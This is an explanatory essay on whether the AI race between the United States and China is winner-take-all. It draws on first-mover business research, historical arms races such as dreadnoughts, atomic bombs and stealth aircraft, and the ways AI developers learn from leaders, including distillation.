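# Is the AI race winner-take-all? Followers, control of the chip supply chain and the limits of going first

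## What would it mean for one country to win the AI race?

The "AI race" is the competition among companies and governments, especially in the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Many people who use the phrase mean that the contest is winner-take-all, so that the first country to arrive gains nearly all the benefit and keeps it. Judging that view requires knowing what the competitors are building and what would count as winning.

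### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Like other modern AI models, it consists of a vast collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A training program sets these weights by repeatedly showing the model examples, measuring its mistakes and adjusting the weights to reduce them.

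The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of developing an AI model. Developers first gather and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns broad patterns from that data, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples, human ratings and problems whose answers a computer can check. This takes less computing power but a lot of labour. Much of the improvement during 2025 came from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, so better algorithms and the people who devise them matter as well as scale. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

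Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing power, or compute, used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The biggest sites draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that one site of that size, which Amazon built for Anthropic, cost about $35 billion, though this is not the cost of a single model, since a data centre serves many training runs and users.

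The breakdown of costs for a single model is less certain, because companies publish little. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) attributes 60 to 74% of the total to computing hardware, 22 to 33% to research staff and 2 to 7% to energy, not counting the staff's shares in the company. Those proportions may have shifted since. Electricity matters more than its small share suggests, since a developer that cannot get a gigawatt of power cannot run a gigawatt's worth of chips, whatever it is willing to pay.

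In late 2026 the leading AI developers are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Which of them is ahead depends on the week and on the test. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a score that combines many tests (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). That same month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. Even leading models do not yet match a good employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard that the group expects of its staff.

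Instead of a single champion, China has a changing group of dozens of strong AI developers, which Gul (2026) contrasts with the three American companies in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. The best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points to Fable's 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI.

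A "country" in the AI race is a government together with companies that it mostly neither funds nor owns, so describing the race as one between countries obscures who pays for it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* compares about $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024.

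### The language of the race

The best-known official statement of the race view is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". In its opening statement, President Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits", though the same sentence on the government's *AI Action Plan* web page has "security" in place of "military". The introduction then compares the contest to the space race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes and criticises this introduction.

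Read literally, that sentence allows for both the leader and everybody else to benefit broadly. The winner-take-all reading comes from the words around it, "dominance" and "unchallenged", and from what politicians have added. Arbel and Tokson collect examples from both parties. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", or AI under China's control. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, said that a country that falls behind on AI falls behind everywhere. Companies talk this way too. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's description of the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030", and argues that officials and firms use the race mainly as a reason to avoid regulation. Abiri points out that this reasoning assumes a burst of speed produces a lasting lead.

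Critics object to the race metaphor. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* faults Washington for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". Arbel and Tokson accept that the metaphor fitted the space race, where a country could plant a flag on the Moon, but argue that AI has no equivalent moment.

### What could serve as a finish line

The only serious candidate for what winning would mean is a "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a technological and other superiority sufficient for the leader to "achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) builds its account of the race on this definition. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. In the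 paper's reconstruction, advocates of racing to AGI assume that it is feasible soon, that sole control of it would confer a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or soon will be.

This definition distinguishes an AI race from ordinary economic competition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that there is no GDP race. Countries compete to grow richer, but no level of output ends the competition, and the country in second place is still rich and may be first in twenty years. A decisive strategic advantage would end the competition, because the loser could not try again.

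The case for racing depends on what happens to the loser, as a simple game shows. Two countries each choose to race or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3. The numbers only rank the outcomes, but the 0 reflects the assumption that the winner dominates the loser. Suppose instead that a country that holds back while its rival races can catch up later, and so gets 2.5. Holding back against a racing rival (2.5) is now better than racing (2), so it is no longer true that a country must race because others will.

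In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China the US should have. They favoured widening the lead before slowing down for safety, but none of them had a clear answer. Their implicit answer was that a larger lead is always better, which is how people think about an advantage in a continuing rivalry, not in a race with an end.

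### Three premises behind "winner-take-all"

For one country to win in the strong sense, three things have to be true together:

1. The lead lasts.
2. The lead turns into power that others cannot match.
3. The leader does not depend on other countries for what it needs to stay ahead.

People often argue as if these were one claim. They are separate, and each can fail while the other two hold.

Even if a country made everything it needed and its best models gave it the upper hand over any rival without them, its superiority would last only a few months if rivals built equally good models in that time. A stand-off would follow. Individual models have not led for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capability index for roughly a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for even a third as long. A country's lead may outlast any company's, because the lead can pass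 from one American company to another while the United States stays in front. But staying in front is not enough for the winner-take-all view, which also requires rivals to remain far enough behind for the gap to be decisive. In *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration undertakes to stop adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment", which suggests that it thinks rivals could copy the American lead.

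A self-sufficient country with a lasting lead may still fail to get its way. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the claim that some possible AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States can build such an AI soon enough to justify the effort. Being much stronger is not enough to establish the second claim, since the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and, in Mateusz's judgement, failed in all three. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so even very advanced AI might not disarm them. They argue that to win a military race for good, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy its capacity for AI research or threaten it with annihilation.

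The former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, an advocate of racing quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to bring a decisive economic and military advantage. Wars fought with ordinary weapons are weak evidence about that case. But nobody has observed the effects of superintelligence, and people and institutions have to use AI before it can make a country strong. The White House plan's chapter on adoption says that "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large organisations, is holding back AI's potential, not a shortage of models.

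Finally, a country could hold a lasting lead that confers great power and still buy its most advanced chips, or the machines and minerals for making them, from abroad. Its suppliers could then bargain for a share of the proceeds or refuse to sell. In that case a group of countries has won, and the leader keeps its position only while the group holds together. The administration concedes in the Action Plan that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid, and it lists restoring American chip manufacturing among its aims. Arbel and Tokson's own counterexamples to the idea that knowledge always leaks are stealth aircraft and EUV lithography, which prints chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Both are manufacturing technologies in which leads have held for decades. If the most durable leads are in manufacturing, a country can be first in AI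 models and still depend on another country's manufacturing lead.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), published in *Foreign Affairs*, offers a way to debate the race without first agreeing on the future. Jake Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman previously built AI systems for the US government. They ask three questions, each with two possible answers, which together give eight possible worlds. The first is whether AI will progress towards superintelligence, including AI that improves itself, or stay "bounded and jagged", impressive at some tasks, weak at others and eventually up against limits. The second is whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, for example through theft or distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). The third is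 whether China is racing for the frontier or means to imitate later and put its effort into using AI.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What the United States would face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Sole leadership, and the problem of how to use it |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Rapid spread of dangerous capabilities |
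| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief period alone at the top |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long, grinding contest in innovation |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead with time to use it |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread its systems around the world |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | A contest over deployment, as with 5G mobile networks |

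Only the first two worlds come close to winner-take-all. Even there, Sullivan and Feldman treat a permanent lead as the limiting case, and they expect China to start racing at once if the United States reached superintelligence alone. Worlds 3 and 4 have superintelligence but no lasting winner, and the lasting leader in World 6 does not dominate. The table separates how long a lead lasts from how much it is worth, a distinction that talk of a race obscures. Even a short lead can matter. In World 3, they recommend that the United States race defensively, because it would be dangerous to be even briefly behind a rival with superintelligence.

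The paper gives no odds for the eight worlds. It advises governments to pick the one they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how badly the policy would do in the others. The three questions are also linked. American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, can make catching up harder, and whether China races depends partly on how hard Beijing thinks catching up will be. China's intentions are also uncertain. Mateusz, writing in early 2025, found the Chinese leadership mostly interested in particular applications of AI, with no clear statement that it sought a decisive advantage.

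Sullivan and Feldman's framework has no separate axis for dependence on other countries. They treat hardware as part of how hard it is to catch up, and they count allies among the sources of American strength. Yet in World 1, where the case for racing is strongest, they want tighter controls on every layer of the semiconductor supply chain and call coordination with allies essential to enforcing them. So even if the United States reached superintelligence first in that world, it could still need the consent of other governments to keep its rivals from following.

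## When have followers overtaken pioneers in the past?

Business researchers have spent four decades studying whether the first company to enter a market keeps its lead. They call that company the first mover, or pioneer, and later entrants followers. Historians and political scientists have studied how states copy one another's weapons. Companies are an imperfect guide to countries, since a firm that loses one market can sell something else, but there are hundreds of business cases to study and only a handful of military ones.

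### Reasons to go first, and reasons to wait

Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) reviewed the research of the time and identified three ways in which a firm can benefit from going first. One is that the pioneer may stay ahead in technology, through patents or through practice, since a firm that has made more of something usually makes it better and more cheaply. Their later chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, gives the example of Samsung, which released several generations of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, before its rivals did. Samsung used the high early profits from each generation to stay ahead in the next.

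A pioneer can also take scarce assets, such as a mineral deposit, a good shop site or a place in buyers' minds, before rivals arrive. Beefeater took the premium position in the American gin market this way. Lieberman later judged, in his encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage*, that such pre-emption seldom brings a large advantage. Finally, buyers face switching costs. A company that has trained its staff on one product, or a traveller who has collected one airline's points, loses something by changing supplier, so a rival has to offer more than an equally good product.

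Lieberman and Montgomery later added another first-mover advantage, network effects, which arise when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. But *First in, First out?* (Srinivasan et al., 2004), a study of 45 office products and consumer durables, found that strong network effects shortened the pioneer's survival on average. They lengthened it for more radical and more technologically intense products.

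Most of the drawbacks of going first benefit followers, who can free-ride on knowledge that the pioneer paid for. Matsushita, a Japanese electronics company, generally let Sony innovate and then competed through manufacturing and marketing, which earned it a nickname meaning "electronics that have been copied". The economist Edwin Mansfield found that imitators could reproduce a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and that they reproduced 60% of such innovations within four years.

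Followers also face less uncertainty, because they can see pioneers' mistakes. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece gives the example of the Comet, an early jet airliner that de Havilland put into production with technical and commercial flaws. By the time Boeing's design became the standard, de Havilland had committed too much money and lost too much of its reputation to switch.

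Pioneers sometimes lose their lead when the technology changes. Digital Equipment Corporation led the minicomputer market until personal computers destroyed that market. Inertia makes such changes more dangerous, because a successful firm has factories and customers tied to the old product and hesitates to undercut it. Transitron, an early semiconductor company, gave too little attention to the shift from germanium to silicon. Gillette avoided this problem by repeatedly launching razors that took sales from its older ones.

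### How pioneers have fared

For years the statistics favoured pioneers. Many came from PIMS, a database that relied on one person in each business to describe its history. In these data pioneers had an average market share of 29%, against 12 to 15% for late entrants. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, argued that much of this lead came from how researchers had collected the data. The database covered only businesses that still existed, so it left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt. Respondents might not know who had entered a market decades earlier, and those at successful firms had reason to think their own firm had been first. They also had to say only whether their business had been "one of the pioneers", and 52% of businesses were described that way, including several competitors in the same market.

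Golder and Tellis instead traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories through 450 articles and 125 books published at the time. Old sources can give a very different account of who pioneered a market. In the 1960s, for example, the financial press described Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, as the pioneer of restaurant franchising and the most fabulous success among restaurant chains.

The records were too thin to identify the first seller in 14 of the categories, such as soap and flour, so the main results come from the other 36. These results compare pioneers with early leaders, the firms with the largest share when each market began to grow.

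| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years after them in markets that began after the Second World War. Their 28% share is almost exactly what earlier studies had credited to pioneers, and Golder and Tellis suspect that the surveys had counted early leaders as pioneers. Survivor bias accounts for about half of the difference from the older estimates, because excluding failed pioneers raises the pioneers' average share from 10% to 19%.

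Mainframe computers are a typical case. Remington Rand made the first commercial sale, of a Univac, to the US Census Bureau in 1951. IBM entered in 1953 with a sale to the government laboratory at Los Alamos, and by 1955 it dominated the market.

The table makes followers look more successful than they were. Golder and Tellis chose the pioneers by date and the early leaders by success, so the early leaders were bound to look better. The comparison leaves out followers that never became leaders, so the 8% failure rate doesn't apply to an ordinary follower. Lieberman and Montgomery also dispute some of the classifications. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, although it pioneered copying on plain paper. Market share also differs from profit, so a pioneer that had a monopoly for five years and then left the market may still have been very profitable.

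Robinson and Min (2002) made a fairer comparison between 167 pioneers and the 267 firms that entered next in the same American markets for industrial goods. Ten years after entering, 66% of the pioneers had survived, compared with 48% of the early followers. Much of the pioneers' advantage came from the period when they had the market to themselves. The ten-year gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 7 if we count from the arrival of the first rival. Followers did best when they entered about two years after the pioneer, late enough to learn from it but before it became too strong.

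Many of these markets were narrow, and their pioneers were often extending a technology that people already understood, which seems to matter. In Min's dissertation, *Order of market entry and survival risk in really new versus incremental innovation product-markets*, pioneers outlived early followers when the product was an incremental improvement, but not when it was really new. The result for really new products comes from a smaller sample of 55 pioneers and 101 followers.

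A pioneer's lead also fades over time. William Boulding and Markus Christen found that pioneers earned more than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that. Rivals now arrive sooner than they used to. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average wait for the first competitor fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years between 1967 and 1986.

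Lieberman himself has become more sceptical. He told UCLA Anderson Review in *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though he thinks going first is better in some circumstances. Researchers still disagree about how large the advantage is, partly because they define markets and pioneers differently. But even the older, more generous estimates are far from winner-take-all, since a firm with 29% of a market is doing well while its competitors still have most of it.

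### Who profits from an invention

Teece first argued in 1986 that who profits from an invention depends on complementary assets, which are the factories, distribution, servicing and reputation that turn it into something people can buy and use. These assets matter most when the invention is easy to copy, because the profit then goes to whoever already owns them, even if someone else was first. An inventor whose work is hard to copy has time to build these assets or can hire them from others.

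Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, invented the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use such a complex machine, and EMI had little experience of providing either. General Electric and another American firm, Technicare, already sold medical equipment and had the staff to support it. They copied the essential features of EMI's scanner and improved on it, and by 1978 EMI had lost the lead. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, the same year that the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to sell itself to another company.

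A small firm called MITS sold the first personal computer, and IBM later overtook it with a machine released in 1981. IBM's technology was ordinary, but buyers trusted its name and shops were willing to stock its products. IBM also published the technical details that other companies needed to write software and build accessories, and by mid-1983 about 3,000 such products were available. The same openness let rivals build compatible machines. IBM eventually lost much of the profit to Microsoft and Intel, which supplied the operating system and processor for both IBM's machines and the compatible ones.

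Teece applied the argument to countries. He doubted that the United States could prosper for long by designing products and leaving Japan, Korea or Taiwan to make them, because low-cost manufacturers would capture most of the profit. The American company RCA did most of the work of developing colour television, but neither it nor its American licensees could manufacture competitively, and they did not get the largest share of the profits. A government that controls access to an asset a foreign inventor cannot find elsewhere can also demand a larger share of the proceeds. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, bring the most benefit to the country that spreads them through its economy.

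Teece picked his cases to illustrate a theory, so they cannot show how often it holds. A pioneer can also depend on suppliers, even before it has any rivals. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor studied the machines that print patterns on chips. They found that firms that pioneered a new generation of these machines did not succeed if other companies did not yet have ready the masks and light-sensitive chemicals the machines needed.

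### Battleships and atomic bombs

States have stronger reasons than companies to copy their rivals, and fewer scruples about how they do it. In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, which was faster and better armoured than earlier battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them. It made every existing battleship obsolete, so Britain lost much of the value of its own older fleet.

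According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), Germany copied Britain's Dreadnought within three to five years. It did so with little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and even though its naval leadership had ignored intelligence about the new design and held up research on turbines. German companies were making modern turbines by 1910 or 1911. Krupp's 6-inch armour was about as effective as 8-inch British plate, and German equipment for aiming guns at long range became at least as good as Britain's. At Jutland in 1916, the two fleets hit their targets at about the same rate.

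Robert Farley points out in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that Japan and the United States thought of a battleship with only big guns before Britain did, but Britain built its own, the Dreadnought, faster.

Yet Germany did not overtake Britain at sea. According to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*, Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, warned his colleagues in 1909 that without eight more dreadnoughts Britain would have only 16 modern battleships to Germany's 13 by 1911. A public panic followed, and the government ordered six battleships and two battlecruisers in that year's programme, according to Ross's *Dreadnought* (2004). Britain's lead in design lasted a few years at most, but it kept its lead in numbers through the First World War because it was willing and able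 to pay for more ships.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, when the CIA still thought 1953 the most likely date. Spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on details of the design. Within days of bombing Hiroshima, the US government had also published the Smyth Report, which outlined the methods that worked. The bombing had already resolved the biggest uncertainty by showing that a bomb was possible. Even with this help, the Soviet Union had to find uranium and pay for a huge industry to turn it into plutonium.

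While it was the only country with nuclear weapons, the United States could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union, which installed communist governments across eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin in 1948. The United States had few bombs at first, and using them would have meant starting another war. A technology that could disarm a rival without a war might give its owner more leverage.

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, argues that a state's ability to adopt a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far the armed forces must reorganise to use it. The spread of nuclear weapons fits this theory. They are expensive but require relatively little reorganisation, so a state that can pay for them can usually learn to use them. Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require extensive reorganisation, because pilots, deck crews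 and escort ships need years of practice together. Innovations of this kind spread slowly and give the leader a longer advantage, but the leader need not be the inventor. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, and the United States and Japan overtook it between the world wars.

### Why stealth aircraft have been harder to copy

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that the most advanced weapons are now too complex for a country to repeat what Germany did with the Dreadnought, even if it is good at spying. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each can interfere with others. The F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005, runs on 1.7 million lines of software. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch are enough to make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

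Gilli and Gilli argue that complexity hinders imitators in two ways. First, a country needs laboratories, test facilities, machine tools and skilled engineers to turn a stolen design into a working weapon. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Second, civilian industry can supply less of this capacity than it could a century ago, when car factories could switch to making aircraft, because modern weapons need skills and equipment that few civilian companies use.

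The other obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and cannot fully write down. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a later stealth fighter, so a defector could reveal only a fragment of what they knew together. Even a country that has such knowledge can lose it. When the United States needed more of a material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, it repeatedly failed to reproduce the material because few records survived and nearly all the experts had retired or left. A spy who stole those records would have faced the same problem. The United States took ten years and spent more than $90 million before it succeeded.

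Gilli and Gilli's main modern case is China's attempt to build stealth aircraft. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they list China's apparent advantages: a Soviet physicist had explained in print how to reduce radar reflections in 1962, China examined an American stealth aircraft lost over Serbia in the 1990s, and it ran a massive espionage campaign. They still judged American stealth unrivalled in 2019, some twenty years after the Chinese programme began. Japan also struggled. It had access to American technology and a superb electronics industry, but its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

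Farley doubts that battleships and stealth fighters are comparable. The Dreadnought combined existing technologies in a new way, while stealth came from research at the frontier. Germany's success with battleships and China's difficulties with stealth may therefore reflect the kind of invention more than the period it came from. Farley suggests precision-guided weapons as a better modern equivalent of the Dreadnought, since they also combine existing parts, and China seems to have mastered them better than stealth. If he is right, complexity protects a lead in some military technologies but not in others, even within one country's armed forces.

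The Gillis' evidence also stops in 2018, and China has since begun mass-producing its own stealth fighter, the J-20. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) quotes a Pentagon report that places China "at, or near, the frontier of numerous advanced technologies", but it still counts the difficulty of copying as a limit on what China can absorb from abroad. A rival can also weaken a lead without copying anything. The Gillis wrote in War on the Rocks that better radar had eroded some of the advantages of early stealth aircraft. In 2019 they argued that computers, including AI, can only complement the judgment of experienced engineers, and this is the part of their argument most likely to need revision.

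### What favours followers and what favours pioneers

Followers do best when the pioneer's knowledge is easy to copy. Teece cites the simplex method, an algorithm for solving certain planning problems, as a technology that is almost impossible to protect, because anyone who reads a description can use it. His opposite example is Coca-Cola's syrup formula. A firm can also share most of a technology and keep control of one part. For example, petrochemical companies license their processes but supply the catalyst themselves. Chemical analysis does not reveal how to make the catalyst, so a customer who breaks the contract may have to close the plant.

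Tacit skill favours whoever already has it, which is often the pioneer. This is one reason only one company sells EUV lithography machines. But skilled people change jobs and take some of the pioneer's knowledge with them. Large capital requirements keep out poor competitors but do not necessarily protect the pioneer. They favour the competitor with the most money and the will to spend it. In the battleship race that was Britain, the pioneer, but in mainframes it was IBM, a follower. Golder and Tellis think that early leaders succeeded largely because they committed large resources to markets that others had opened.

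Fast technological change usually hurts pioneers. Golder and Tellis found that 67% of pioneers in their sample failed in durable goods such as video recorders, against 28% in non-durable goods such as soft drinks. They attribute the difference to faster technological change in durables. European mobile phone companies that had pioneered 2G networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when 3G arrived, according to a 2016 study described in UCLA Anderson Review. But fast change can also hurt followers. Gilli and Gilli point out that copying a weapon is only worthwhile if the imitator finishes before the weapon is obsolete.

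Which effect is stronger depends on whether experience with one generation of a technology helps with the next. Samsung's experience with each memory chip helped it make the next one and extend its lead, while Digital Equipment's experience with minicomputers was little help in selling personal computers. Franco, Sarkar and colleagues (2009) studied high-technology industries that had passed through several generations of products, and found that early entry benefited only pioneers with strong technical capabilities. Technically weak pioneers were less likely to survive than firms that waited or stayed out of the new generation.

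## How do AI developers learn from the leader?

Followers in AI can watch what the leader achieves, read its papers, download its models, hire its staff, train on its models' answers or steal its files. Economists call this a spillover, meaning that others obtain knowledge more cheaply than the developer that first paid for it. A follower may get anything from a hint to a finished model, and the leader can often learn from its followers in the same ways.

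### Proof that something works

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers had long speculated that this extra computing would give models new abilities. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the release itself showed that the approach worked at scale, which had been the main question. Competitors could now commit people and chips to it with much less fear that it would fail. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

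DeepSeek also seems to have used much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and that training o1 took 4 × 10^25, ten times as many. The o1 figure is a speculative guess, which assumes that OpenAI started from its earlier model GPT-4o and added relatively little compute in post-training. The four months are also an uncertain measure of how far behind DeepSeek was, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* also reports, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement.

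A follower can learn a lot from a rough description of the leader's system, as a case from biology shows. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. A small team of academics knew the broad outline of its design, but DeepMind had not yet published the detailed architecture or the training methods. Within seven months the team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of how well a predicted shape matches the real one, fairly close to AlphaFold 2's 90%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute.

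A follower that knows something is possible has to work out how to do it. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. Watching the leaders may have spared them some failures, but evidently they had to do most of the trial and error themselves.

### Papers, open models and new employers

Developers can also learn the method from a research paper. In 2017 Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need", which described the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google in generative AI. OpenAI still had to find its own chips and data, and be willing to spend heavily on a larger model.

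A follower can run an open-weight model, study its design and adapt it. It usually doesn't get the training data or the record of failed experiments, which would help it build the next model. DeepSeek built some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open Llama models. According to Arbel and Tokson, Meta then reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

Leaders now get much of this knowledge from followers. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that most top American models are closed, while many Chinese companies release their weights with detailed technical reports. That could change, since Alibaba already keeps its best models closed.

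People who change employers take knowledge that papers leave out, such as which ideas a laboratory tried and dropped. They can't take the laboratory's chips, and no one person knows everything that went into a model. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, but others move to the richest companies, especially from universities. The leaders can usually outbid their rivals. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

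### Who gains more from new ideas?

A follower that becomes more efficient may still not close the gap, because the leader may be becoming more efficient too. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If a new technique doubles what every developer gets from its chips, the gap is still more than tenfold. Epoch AI therefore asks whether each way of gaining efficiency (inventing, copying and distilling) helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot.

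Inventing new techniques probably doesn't favour followers over the leader. Scarce compute pushes poorer laboratories to look for savings, and they lose less when a risky idea fails because their training runs are smaller. But testing ideas also takes compute, and experiments account for most of AI laboratories' spending on it. Some inventions, including the transformer, also save more compute in larger models, so they help rich developers most. Compute-rich OpenAI and Google came up with modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that inventing may even favour the leader, though it is also the only one of the three routes that could put a follower in front.

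Copying looks a little more promising for followers, but leaders also read the academic literature and take apart their rivals' open models. Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would be moving ahead in the meantime. Epoch AI cites one economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor proxy for AI capability, but an effect of that size doesn't suggest that spillovers from other firms' research could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

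Arbel and Tokson are more optimistic about followers. They argue that o1 shifted the competition from sheer compute towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate, not just follow. Epoch AI accepts that reasoning models brought an unusually large efficiency gain and doesn't rule out a similar breakthrough, but the company that first developed these models had plenty of compute.

### What distillation keeps and loses

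To distil a stronger model (the teacher), a developer sends it many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Reuters described this case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to use one expensive query repeatedly.

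Distillation can work very well. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (the short fragments of text that language models process). Epoch AI compares the distilled models' scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest; MATH, a set of mostly easier contest problems; and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
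|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student still gets most of the MATH problems right, but its AIME score is almost two-thirds lower than its teacher's. On GPQA, where each question has four possible answers, it does only a little better than guessing. A developer that tested only on MATH would think distillation had preserved nearly all of the teacher's ability. Distilled models are also more likely to do well on particular tests and worse elsewhere. For instance, OpenAI's "mini" models often do badly at recalling facts.

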